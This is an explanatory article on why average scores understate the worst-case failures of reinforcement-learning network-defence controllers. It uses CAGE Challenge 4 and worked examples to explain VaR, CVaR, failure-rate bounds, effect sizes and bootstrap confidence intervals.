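# Worst-case versus average performance of learned controllers in network intrusion detection

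## Learned security controllers and how they are scored

A learned security controller is a trained program that observes a computer network and chooses security actions, such as raising an alert, isolating a host (a single computer on the network) or blocking traffic. Researchers build them because human staff cannot read and act on every alert in time. They usually compare controllers by their average performance over many simulated attacks or traffic records. An average gives little idea of how severe a controller's failures are, and attackers have every reason to look for those failures.

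### From detection to response

Intrusion detection means watching the events in a computer system or network for signs that someone has broken its security policy or is about to. This is roughly the definition in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST. The causes of such incidents it lists include worms and spyware, outsiders who get in over the internet, and employees who misuse their privileges. Many suspicious events are innocent, such as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. Some detection software watches traffic on the network, often at its boundary, and some watches the logs, processes and files of one host.

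NIST distinguishes a detection system, which automates monitoring, from a prevention system, which can also try to stop what it finds. Detectors and controllers differ in much the same way. A detector is a trained program that only labels traffic as benign or malicious, and it becomes part of a controller when its labels trigger actions. A false alarm from a detector takes up some of an analyst's time, but if it leads a controller to isolate a host, a user loses access to a working computer. A controller also changes the network it monitors, so one bad action can affect everything it observes afterwards.

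Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that companies already run fixed playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears, with no person involved. But they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the controllers in the research literature.

### Training by reward

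In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, using a numerical score. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on its use in security, gives the standard form. At each step, the controller receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work, the policy is a neural network. The simulator then moves the computer network to a new state and returns a number, the reward. An episode is one attack-and-defence sequence of fixed length, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In most network-defence simulators, every reward is zero or a penalty, so returns are negative and a return nearer zero is better.

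Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average over everything that chance decides, including the layout of the network, the attacker's moves and any random choice in the policy itself. Averaging therefore comes in during training, before anyone has tested anything. Leave γ aside and suppose that one controller loses 100 points in every episode, while another loses nothing in 99 episodes and 10,000 points in the hundredth. By this objective they are equally good.

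A run is one complete training from one random seed, the number that starts the random number generators. Several runs of the same method give different controllers, sometimes very different ones.

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules and that the learner sees its full state. McFadden and colleagues argue that security breaks both assumptions, since attackers adapt and defenders cannot see, for instance, which passwords an intruder has already stolen. The reward is another weak point. Designers typically combine many penalties and incentives by hand, which means deciding, for example, how many hours of lost work are as bad as one compromised server. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, call such equivalences potentially arbitrary. If the reward is badly chosen, a controller can earn a high return and still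 be useless. McFadden and colleagues give the example of one that locks every account.

### A concrete setting: CAGE Challenge 4

Learned controllers are trained in simulators because it is too risky to let a half-trained one experiment on a live company network. The best-known simulated environments come from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in August 2021. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, organises the challenges. All of them run on CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator of networks, attackers and defenders. The fourth challenge, released in February 2024, was the first to require a team of defenders on an enterprise network. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*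 (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) attributes this choice to the difficulty of scaling a single learned defender to a large network.

The scenario in the public description, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, is a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Its defended part has seven security zones: a restricted zone and an operational zone in each of two deployed networks, and three zones in the headquarters. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and the simulator draws new numbers for each episode. Five agents, each one decision-maker in a team of controllers, defend the base. Four guard one zone each, and the fifth guards all of headquarters. A contractor's network connects to the base over the internet, and no agent defends it.

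An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases: a quiet planning phase, a mission that depends on the first deployed network, and a mission that depends on the second. The attacker starts on a random machine in the contractor's network, and the defenders can never fully remove it from there. It can also appear inside the base when a simulated user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service.

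The standard attacker is a script that records how far it has got with each host it has discovered: known, scanned, entered as an ordinary user, or under full control. It then draws its next move from a fixed table of probabilities. For example, when it has full control of a host in a part of the network it has already scanned, it chooses with equal probability between Impact, which attacks the operational service, and an action that degrades the host for its users. TTCP's tutorial *Agents* shows a sample sequence against defenders that do nothing, in which the attacker scans, probes several hosts, breaks into one, raises its privileges there and tries Impact, all within 20 steps.

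The defending agents observe little of this directly. For each host in its zone, an agent receives two yes-or-no signals, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. It also receives the current phase, which connections between zones are open and which should be, and a few bits of message from its teammates. The signals can miss attacks and raise false alarms. A fast probe of a host has a 75% chance of raising a flag, and a slower, stealthier probe has a 25% chance. Each ordinary user action has a 1% chance of being flagged as malicious.

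Each agent uses this evidence to choose among a few actions: analysing a host (two steps), setting up a decoy service (two steps), removing malicious processes (three steps), restoring a host to a known good state (five steps), and blocking or reopening traffic between zones (one step). An agent cannot cancel an action once it has begun. Rice and colleagues found in the code that if a program sends a new action to a busy agent, the simulator drops it without an error. The agent's documented observation does not include whether it is busy.

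The two most forceful actions can themselves lose the team points. Restore makes a host unavailable to its user while it runs, and the team loses points whenever a user cannot work. The number of points depends on the zone and the phase. In an operational zone whose mission is active, the team loses 10 points for each failed piece of local work, the same as for one Impact by the attacker there. Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator deducts one point for every Restore, including those it drops, a penalty missing from the challenge's published tables. A Restore that interrupts two attempts to work in that zone therefore loses the team 21 points, whether or not the attacker was ever on the host.

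BlockTrafficZone, the blocking action, cuts the connection between two zones as a firewall rule would. It may keep the attacker from spreading, but it also blocks users who need the connection, with a penalty of up to 5 points per failure. TTCP's *Control Traffic*, another tutorial, calls blocking risky for this reason. The score omits some drawbacks. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, includes among these the burden that repeated firewall changes put on the staff who must approve and track them.

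TTCP calculates the official score by running each team of five agents through 100 randomised episodes against the scripted attacker, a total of 50,000 steps. The evaluation program can report a standard deviation as well as the mean, but the leaderboard uses only the mean.

### Six levels of averaging

Published results average over different things, and an average at one level can hide a failure at another.

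| Level | What the average runs over | A bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic record | Labelled connections in a test set | An attack that the detector labels benign |
| Step | Moments within one episode | A spell in which the attacker controls a vital server |
| Agent | Members of the defending team | One zone falls while the others hold |
| Episode | Repeated simulations with one trained controller | An episode in which the attacker takes the network and keeps it |
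| Run | Controllers from the same method with different seeds | A training that ends in a poor controller |
| Attacker type | The opponents in the test | An opponent that defeats a controller which stops the others |

Most detectors are scored on individual traffic records. Suppose a test set has 10,000 records, ten of which come from one rare kind of attack. A detector can miss all ten and still be 99.9% accurate if it labels every other record correctly.

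Within an episode, a controller's score depends on when the simulator measures the network as well as on how the measurements are averaged. Many simulators record the network's state only at the end of each step. Bates and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker holds three machines partway through a step and the defender retakes one before the step ends, so the simulator records only two as compromised. If the defender had retaken all three, the simulator would have recorded no intrusion.

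All agents in CAGE Challenge 4 share one reward, so the total does not show whose zone was compromised. The team loses 10 points when local work is lost in an operational zone during that zone's mission, but only 1 point at other times. An agent that defends its zone badly outside the mission therefore has little effect on the team's return.

Episodes and runs are easy to confuse because both use random seeds. Repeating test episodes shows how one trained controller's performance varies from attack to attack, while repeating the training shows how much the method's results vary. Bates and colleagues do both, with 25 training runs for each experimental setting and 1,000 test episodes for each. An organisation that installs a controller gets the result of only one training run, so an average over 25 runs may describe its controller poorly. Rice and colleagues identify another source of variation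 in CAGE Challenge 4, where the evaluation program fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the policy. A controller that chooses its actions at random from a set of probabilities can therefore get a different mean score each time it is tested on the same 100 scenarios.

The test designer chooses the mix of attackers. An early CAGE challenge tested each defender against three attackers at three episode lengths and averaged the nine results, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a winning entry. One attacker took no action, so a third of the final score came from episodes in which a defender had only to avoid doing harm. The fourth challenge uses only one type of attacker, so its scores don't show how defenders would perform against another type. Silva tests against three attackers: the standard script, a variant that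 spends longer on reconnaissance, and one that uses reinforcement learning against a defender with a fixed policy.

### Expected performance and a choosing attacker

An average describes expected performance under the tested mix of conditions, but an attacker can choose the conditions. If attacker type k makes up a share pₖ of the test and the controller's mean return against it is μₖ, the reported score is the sum of pₖμₖ over all types. An attacker who knew the controller's weakness would pick the type with the lowest μₖ, and the shares would no longer affect the expected return. For example, a controller that loses 50 points on average to nine attackers in ten and 1,050 to the tenth scores −150, which is better than a rival that loses 160 to every attacker. Against an attacker who can choose, the first controller loses 1,050 points and the rival still loses 160.

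Real attackers fall between the random draw and the perfect choice. They decide their own pace, route, target and degree of stealth, and unlike the scripts they do not have to take turns. But they cannot control the random numbers inside the defender's policy, and they may lack the knowledge or the repeated attempts needed to find a weakness. Much hostile traffic is also automatic and indiscriminate, and minimising expected loss is sensible for an organisation that faces mostly that kind. Measures based only on the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR, the mean over a stated worst share of outcomes), are also insufficient on their own, because they count a terrible episode caused by bad luck the same as one an attacker could cause at will.

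## Measures of worst-case performance

Suppose two controllers each defend the same network for 100 episodes. Controller A loses 10 points in 95 episodes and 200 points in the other 5. Controller B loses 22 points every time. A's mean loss is (95 × 10 + 5 × 200) / 100 = 19.5 points, against 22 for B, so A ranks higher by the mean. An organisation that can absorb a loss of 22 points but not one of 200 should still choose B. Several measures of bad outcomes rank B higher, but all have limitations, and some rank A higher if their settings are poorly chosen.

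### Signs and tail shares

The same measure can appear with opposite signs in different papers. Lower losses and higher returns are better, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail of a loss distribution and the lower tail of a return distribution. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses the upper tail of a cost, while *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the lower tail of a return. Changing the sign converts one into the other, so a return of −200 is a loss of 200, and the minimum return and the maximum loss describe the same episode. Silva's results for CAGE Challenge 4 include both negative tail figures for returns, where higher is better, and positive operational costs, where lower is better.

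Papers also differ in how they state the percentage for a tail measure. Many give the tail share α, so 5% means the worst twentieth of cases. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses a confidence level instead, so its 95% corresponds to a tail share of 5%. Confusing the two can change a result greatly. A loses an average of 200 points in its worst 5% of episodes, but 20 in its worst 95%.

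### The minimum

Write L for the loss in an episode. The minimum return over n episodes, with its sign reversed, is the largest loss:

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

The largest loss in any episode is 200 for controller A and 22 for controller B. This measure ignores frequency, so A would score 200 whether it lost that much in one episode or in fifty. It also depends on the length of the test. A disaster with a 1% chance per episode has a 63% chance of occurring in 100 episodes and is almost certain to occur in 1,000. A controller therefore tends to look worse the longer it is tested, and worst losses from tests of different lengths are not comparable. A single simulator fault can also determine the result. The worst episode in a random sample may be much milder than the worst one possible, which is a reason to search for failures deliberately.

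### The quantile, or value at risk

A quantile is less sensitive to a single episode. In finance it goes by the name of value at risk (VaR), and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the standard definition for losses:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α

VaR at a tail share α is the lowest threshold that losses exceed in at most a share α of cases. At a tail share of 10%, A's VaR is 10, because 95% of its episodes lose no more than that. B's is 22. A therefore does better on VaR at 10%, as it does on the mean, and it would still do better on VaR if the five bad episodes had lost 200,000 points each. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, attribute this to VaR being the smallest loss in the worst cases. They argue that it is more natural to ask how large the loss is on average in those cases.

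VaR can also jump when the tail share changes slightly. A's VaR is 10 at a share of 6% and 200 at 4%. At exactly 5%, it depends on the convention. The definition above gives a loss of 10, while the matching definition for returns in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) gives a return of −200. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) explains that a distribution with gaps between its possible values can have a lower and an upper quantile at the same level, and that neither is obviously correct.

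VaR can also understate a network's risk when someone assesses each zone separately. Suppose each of two zones has an independent 4% chance of losing 100 points in an episode. Each zone's VaR at 5% is zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the VaR of their total loss is 100. Acerbi and Tasche warn of the same problem in banking, where enough capital for each branch separately can be too little for the whole bank.

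### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst share α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* lists other names for it, including mean shortfall and tail VaR. Acerbi and Tasche call the same quantity expected shortfall.

The average loss over the worst episodes in a test gives an estimate of CVaR. A's five worst episodes lose 200 points each, so its CVaR at 5% is 200. Its ten worst are those five and five ordinary ones, so its CVaR at 10% is (5 × 200 + 5 × 10) / 10 = 105. B's CVaR is 22 at both shares, lower than A's in both cases. In the example of the two zones, CVaR at 5% is 80 for each zone and about 103 for the pair, so the joint figure does not exceed the sum of the separate ones, 160.

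Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and Bates and colleagues both print a shorter formula, the mean of all outcomes at least as bad as the VaR. It is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when many episodes have the same result. A's VaR at 10% is a loss of 10, and all 100 of its episodes lose at least 10. The short formula therefore averages all of them and gives 19.5, the ordinary mean, where the right answer is 105. Ties like these are likely when the outcome is a small whole number, such as the number of servers lost. The general formula avoids the problem:

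CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

For A at 10%, t = 10 gives the smallest value. Losses exceed 10 by 190 points in 5% of episodes, so the average excess over all episodes is 9.5, and the result is 10 + 9.5/0.1 = 105. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, point out that discrete cases are important in practice because so many models rely on scenarios and finite samples. Tests of network defenders also rely on them.

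CVaR equals the mean at a tail share of 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as the share shrinks towards zero. Unlike VaR, it changes smoothly with the share. A's CVaR, for example, falls from 200 at a share of 5% to 168 at 6% and 105 at 10%.

CVaR can also be interpreted in terms of an attacker who chooses the conditions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes it as the expected loss after an opponent has changed the probabilities in the most harmful way, without making any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before. With α at 10%, the opponent can make A's bad episodes ten times as likely, raising their chance from 5% to 50%. A's expected loss is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 10 = 105, which matches the CVaR calculated earlier. A real attacker has no such limit, since someone who has found a reliable way to cause the 200-point failure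 can cause it every time.

CVaR ignores losses outside the tail. A controller that lost nothing in 95 episodes and 22 points in each of the other 5 would have the same CVaR at 5% as B, although it would clearly be better. Within the tail, CVaR is still an average, so ten losses of 105 give the same CVaR at 10% as A's five losses of 200 and five of 10. CVaR also does not adjust for episodes that no controller could have defended well. Regret is designed to do this by measuring the gap between what a controller achieved and the best achievable in the same scenario.

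A CVaR figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which cases it covers. Chan and colleagues distinguish CVaR across training runs from CVaR across repeated tests of one trained controller. If 25 training runs all produce controllers like A, and a researcher averages each controller's score over many episodes before computing CVaR across the runs, every run scores about 19.5, including the worst. The CVaR is then also about 19.5 and does not reflect the 200-point episodes.

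Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, show how large the gap between mean and tail can be in trained controllers. They tested simulated robots that were supposed to keep a safety cost within 25 per episode. In one navigation task, one method had a mean cost of 20, within the budget, but a CVaR at 10% of 204. They report the ratio as 10.2. The ratio cannot exceed 10 for a cost that is never negative, because the worst tenth of episodes cannot account for more than the total cost, so the extra 0.2 presumably comes from rounding. Nearly all of the cost therefore came from one episode in ten. The study tested robots, not network defenders, and most of its results rest on three training runs.

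### Catastrophic episodes and broken budgets

Tail means are hard to explain to someone who has to approve a controller. A rate is easier. The catastrophic-episode rate is the share of episodes in which some measure of harm H crosses a stated threshold θ:

(number of episodes with H > θ) / n

With a threshold of 100 points lost, the rate is 5% for A and 0% for B. With a threshold of 15, it is 5% for A and 100% for B, and with a threshold of 250, it is 0% for both. The rate does not measure how far an episode goes past the threshold, so with a threshold of 100, a loss of 101 counts the same as a loss of 10,000.

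Worst-case results also depend on what H measures. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if its mean alert level exceeds 8. By this standard, none of the 140 episodes with a defender that did nothing were catastrophic, compared with 10.7% of episodes with a defender that acted at random. Yet the random defender had the better mean return, −5,149 against −6,792. The alert level reflects what the sensors have flagged, which in this simulator can differ a good deal from what the attacker controls.

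The budget violation rate has the same form, but the quantity is an operational cost C and the threshold is a budget B:

(number of episodes with C > B) / n

Silva sets three budgets per episode for the whole team: 50 Restore commands as a proxy for downtime, 10 Restores issued when the agent could see no alert, and 20 commands that block or reopen traffic. The budget violation rate does not measure security. The defender that did nothing never exceeded the downtime budget, since it never restored a machine. The Restore count is also an imprecise measure of downtime, because restoring a vital server counts the same as restoring an idle laptop, and the count may include commands that the simulator drops because the agent is busy.

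An average within budget doesn't imply a low violation rate. One of Silva's controllers used an average of 48.2 Restores per episode, just under the limit of 50, but exceeded the limit in 13.8% of episodes. Reporting a separate violation rate for each budget can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many episodes broke at least one budget. In a test of 100 episodes with an added screening step, the violation rates were 5% for downtime, 8% for Restores without an alert and 31% for traffic changes. From these figures alone, the share of episodes that broke at least one budget could be from 31% to 44%.

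*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of episodes with a violation and the CVaR of the number of violations. The study trained programs to play a survival game under rules such as a ban on killing harmless creatures. Four training methods were indistinguishable on a plot of mean return against mean violation rate, but they differed in their worst tenth of episodes. With mean returns matched, a method that applied a budget of one violation to every episode averaged 1.04 violations in that tenth, while one that weighed violations against reward averaged 2.20.

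If the CVaR of a cost at 10% is within the budget, then fewer than a tenth of episodes can exceed the budget, because otherwise the whole worst tenth would lie above it and so would their mean. A low violation rate does not guarantee that the CVaR is within the budget, since a single enormous overrun can push the CVaR over the budget while the violation rate stays at 1%.

### The weakest agent

The same problem can arise within a single episode when a team of agents defends the network. Suppose four agents detect every attack in their parts of the network and a fifth detects half of the attacks in its part. The mean detection rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, which is the right figure for an attacker who picks a route at random. But an attacker who knows about the weak agent and can reach its part of the network faces a detection rate of 0.5.

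A worst-agent score can mean two different things, however. If dᵢₑ is the score of agent i in episode e, the score of the agent that is worst on average is

the minimum over agents i of the mean over episodes of dᵢₑ

and the average score of the worst agent in each episode is

the mean over episodes of the minimum over agents i of dᵢₑ

In the example above, the fifth agent is the weakest in every episode, and if it detects half of the attacks each time, both scores are 0.5. Suppose instead that the five agents fail in rotation, with one missing every attack in each episode and the other four missing none. Each agent then detects 80% of attacks over the whole test, so the agent that is worst on average scores 0.8, but the per-episode score is 0 because the worst agent in each episode detects nothing. The per-episode score can never be higher than the other score. Singh and colleagues draw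 a similar distinction for budgets, where averaging before the comparison lets good episodes offset bad ones.

Which score to use depends on the attacker. The score is 0.8 against an attacker who has to choose a route in advance, knowing only the agents' records, and 0 against one who can watch the defence during the attack and move to whichever part is failing.

Neither score reflects what each agent protects. A weak agent may guard a zone that holds nothing of value, or one that an intruder can reach only by passing three strong agents. Agents may also guard different numbers of zones. In CAGE Challenge 4, the fifth agent guards three of the seven defended zones. If it were the one that detected half of the attacks, the mean over zones would be 0.79, compared with a mean over agents of 0.9. Because the team shares one reward, a tester has to record detections or compromises separately for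 each agent before computing either score.

### Why variance is not enough

Bates and colleagues observe that earlier work on learned network defence reported only the mean reward and its variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Both measure how much results differ from one another, but not how bad the worst ones are. Unusually good episodes raise the variance just as unusually bad ones do, and a controller that fails equally badly in every episode has a variance of zero.

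A third controller, C, loses nothing in 82 episodes and 108 points in each of the other 18. Its mean loss and standard deviation are almost the same as A's, but its worst loss is about half as large.

| Measure (lower is better) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 19.5 | 22 | 19.4 |
| Standard deviation | 41.4 | 0 | 41.5 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest loss | 200 | 22 | 108 |
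| VaR at 10% | 10 | 22 | 108 |
| CVaR at 5% | 200 | 22 | 108 |
| CVaR at 10% | 105 | 22 | 108 |
| Episodes that lose over 100 | 5% | 0% | 18% |
| Episodes that lose over 150 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Estimating controller A's CVaR at 5% from its mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution, gives about 105, roughly half the true figure. Chan and colleagues consider the standard deviation unsuitable for training results in particular, because these often form two clusters, one of runs that learned the task and one of runs that barely improved. They measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Because this range deliberately excludes the tails, they also report CVaR. For all three controllers here, the interquartile range is zero.

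For yes-or-no outcomes, variance adds no information beyond the rate. If a share m of episodes contains a violation, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Singh and colleagues therefore count every violation. The game's built-in flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, which would have made reckless players look much like careless ones.

### Fixing the tail share and the threshold in advance

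The choice between A and C depends on the settings. C has the better CVaR at a tail share of 5% (108 against 200), but A has the better CVaR at 10% (105 against 108). A has fewer catastrophes if a catastrophe means losing more than 100 points, but C has none if it means losing more than 150. A researcher who sees the results before choosing a measure can therefore find a respectable-looking one that favors either controller, perhaps without intending to mislead. Chan and colleagues call this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", a phrase from the literature on false positives in psychology, and designed their measures with as few adjustable settings as they could. Published studies have not settled on one tail share. Bates and colleagues use 5%, while Silva and Tetteh and Fleming use 10%.

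The organisation's needs should determine the settings. The harm threshold can be the point at which a mission fails or a legal duty to report begins. The tail share can reflect how often the organisation expects serious intrusions. If it faces one a month, the worst 5% is about one intrusion every 20 months, and the organisation can consider whether it could survive an average intrusion from that 5%. Silva describes the three budgets in the CAGE tests as stress-test values for the simulator, to be replaced in practice by limits from local service agreements and staffing, and suggests repeating the evaluation over a range of budgets. It is also reasonable to use a range of harm thresholds when nobody can agree on one, provided that the researchers choose the range beforehand and publish every result in it.

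## Effect sizes, sample sizes and what published studies report

Once researchers have chosen their measures, they still have to work out how large the difference between two controllers is and whether the test was long enough to show it. An effect size is a number for how large a difference is. A significance test asks only whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference, and with enough episodes even a trivial difference will pass. Effect sizes can also disagree with one another, as they do for controllers A and B from the previous section. (A loses 10 points in 95 episodes and 200 in the other 5, and B loses 22 every time.)

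### Cohen's d

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the results:

d = (mean loss of B − mean loss of A) / s

For two tests of equal length, s is the square root of the average of the two variances. The mean losses are 19.5 for A and 22 for B, and the standard deviations are 41.4 and 0. This makes s 29.3 and d about 0.09 in A's favour. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A reader who saw only d would conclude that the two controllers are practically the same.

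Rare disasters have little influence on d because they raise the spread as well as the mean. If A lost 200,000 points in each of its five bad episodes, its mean loss would be about 10,000 points, but d would be only 0.32 in B's favour. It would stay below 0.33 however large the losses in those five episodes were.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, puts the ordinary d in a footnote because that measure misleads on skewed data with many zeros. The protocol also reports a version of d based on trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the results. This version would be a poor choice for network defence because trimming would remove all five of A's disasters. The remaining losses would have a mean of 10 and no spread, so calculating d would mean dividing by zero.

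### Cliff's delta and the probability of superiority

Cliff's delta ignores the size of the losses and counts which controller does better:

δ = P(A loses less than B) − P(A loses more than B)

δ runs from −1 to 1. Pairing each of A's 100 episodes with each of B's gives 10,000 pairs. A loses less in 9,500 of them and more in 500, so δ is 0.90 in A's favour. The related probability of superiority is the chance that a random episode with one controller goes better than a random episode with the other, which is 0.95 for A. McGraw and Wong introduced it in 1992 as "common language statistics", according to *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019). If ties count as half a win, δ is twice the probability of superiority minus one. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) gives this relation for Vargha and Delaney's version of the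 statistic.

The conventional labels for δ are negligible below 0.147, small up to 0.33, medium up to 0.474 and large above that. *Thermal Perceptual Thresholds are typical in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a study of heat perception, equates the three cut-offs with d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. The match is only approximate, since those d values convert exactly to δ values of 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. It does not hold for skewed losses, where A's advantage over B is large by δ but below the cut-off for small by d.

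Cliff's delta would still be 0.90 if A's bad episodes lost 200,000 points each. It is also a poor measure for rare yes-or-no outcomes, where it equals the difference between the two rates. If one controller loses a vital server in 1% of episodes and another in 5%, delta is 0.04, which counts as negligible even though the second loses the server five times as often.

### Differences between quantiles and between CVaRs

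Another approach, the shift function, takes the difference between matching quantiles of the two distributions, usually the nine deciles. *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces*, a study of brain responses in younger and older people, uses it with bootstrap confidence intervals, widened so that all nine are likely to contain the true differences at once. Even this comparison misses the problem for A and B, because A loses 10 points and B loses 22 at every decile, a 12-point advantage for A. The order reverses only in the worst twentieth of episodes, and at the 96th percentile of loss A is 178 points worse.

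The difference in CVaR (the mean loss over the worst x% of episodes) measures losses in that region directly. At x = 5, A's CVaR is 200 and B's is 22, so A's mean loss in its worst episodes is about nine times B's.

| Effect size | A against B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.5 points, favours A | Total loss over many episodes |
| Cohen's d | 0.09, favours A | The difference in means relative to the spread |
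| Cliff's delta | 0.90, favours A | Which controller usually does better in an episode |
| Difference at the 90th percentile | 12 points, favours A | Loss in a bad but not extreme episode |
| Difference in CVaR at 5% | 178 points, favours B | Average loss in the worst twentieth of episodes |

An organisation that can spread its losses over many incidents should give most weight to the difference in means, while one that a single breach could ruin should look first at the difference in CVaR. Published studies have both kinds of reader, so they should report the difference in means, Cliff's delta and the difference in CVaR, each with a confidence interval, as well as the number of episodes that crossed the harm threshold. Cohen's d adds little unless the losses are close to normally distributed. The CVaR difference is safer to report in points than as a ratio, because adding a constant to every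 episode's score changes the ratio but not the difference.

### How many episodes a tail claim needs

The official evaluation in CAGE Challenge 4 runs 100 episodes. A controller that fails catastrophically in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 independent episodes without such a failure.

A clean test still limits how common failures can be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

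p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and suggested using it for samples of more than 30. The upper limit is about 0.5% after 600 episodes with no failures and about 3% after 100, which would still allow one failure in every 33 intrusions.

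The table shows how many episodes a tester must run without a failure before claiming that the failure rate is below a stated level.

| Claimed failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| Below 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for organisations that buy a trained controller without being able to inspect it. The procedure uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the failure rate at which as few failures as the tester observed would be improbable. To show at 90% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 45 episodes if none fails, but 77 if one does, 184 if five do and 1,202 if fifty do. These figures assume that the tester fixes the number of episodes beforehand. A tester who keeps adding episodes until the controller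 passes will approve bad controllers too often.

In one of their tests, on a simulated robot with noisy sensors and motors, a controller failed in 4.64% of 10,000 episodes. The limit was 5%, and the controller did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.14% after a correction for testing nine noise settings at once. Controller A's five bad episodes in 100 are much weaker evidence, since the same method gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for its failure rate.

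These calculations require independent episodes. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state for each episode and draw new noise. In CAGE Challenge 4, running the official evaluation six times would produce 600 episodes but only 100 different scenarios, because the program fixes the random seed for the simulated network. Applying the rule of three to all 600 episodes would overstate how much the tester knows about new scenarios. A low bound also doesn't apply to attackers outside the test, such as one who has learned how to cause the failure.

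Episode length also affects reported results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained one algorithm to drive a simulated car out of a valley and cut episodes off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the mean look better and the results vary much less, because they capped the penalty for getting stuck. Network-defence episodes also have a fixed length. If an attacker still controls a server when a CAGE Challenge 4 episode ends at step 500, the defenders receive no further penalty, whereas a real intruder could stay for months.

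### Confidence intervals for CVaR

CVaR has no formula as simple as the rule of three, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which treats the observed episodes as a stand-in for all possible ones. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. From the n observed losses, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
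2. Calculate the CVaR of this new sample.
3. Repeat many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the results. For a 95% interval, take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For controller A, the number of 200-point episodes varies from one new sample to the next. The CVaR at 5% is 200 when a sample contains five or more of them and (200 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 48 when it contains only one. The 95% interval runs from 48 to 200. B always loses 22 points, so the interval for the difference runs from 26 to 178. Even 100 episodes are enough to show that B has the better tail here, but not to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

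The upper end of A's interval is 200 because the bootstrap can only reuse losses that the tester has already seen. If A also had a 1% chance of losing 5,000 points, there would be a 37% chance that 100 episodes contained no such loss, and the interval would then not reflect it. If every episode in a test happened to lose 10 points, the interval would run from 10 to 10, which looks like perfect certainty. A CVaR interval should therefore always be reported with the number of episodes used and, for failures that never occurred, a bound from the rule of three.

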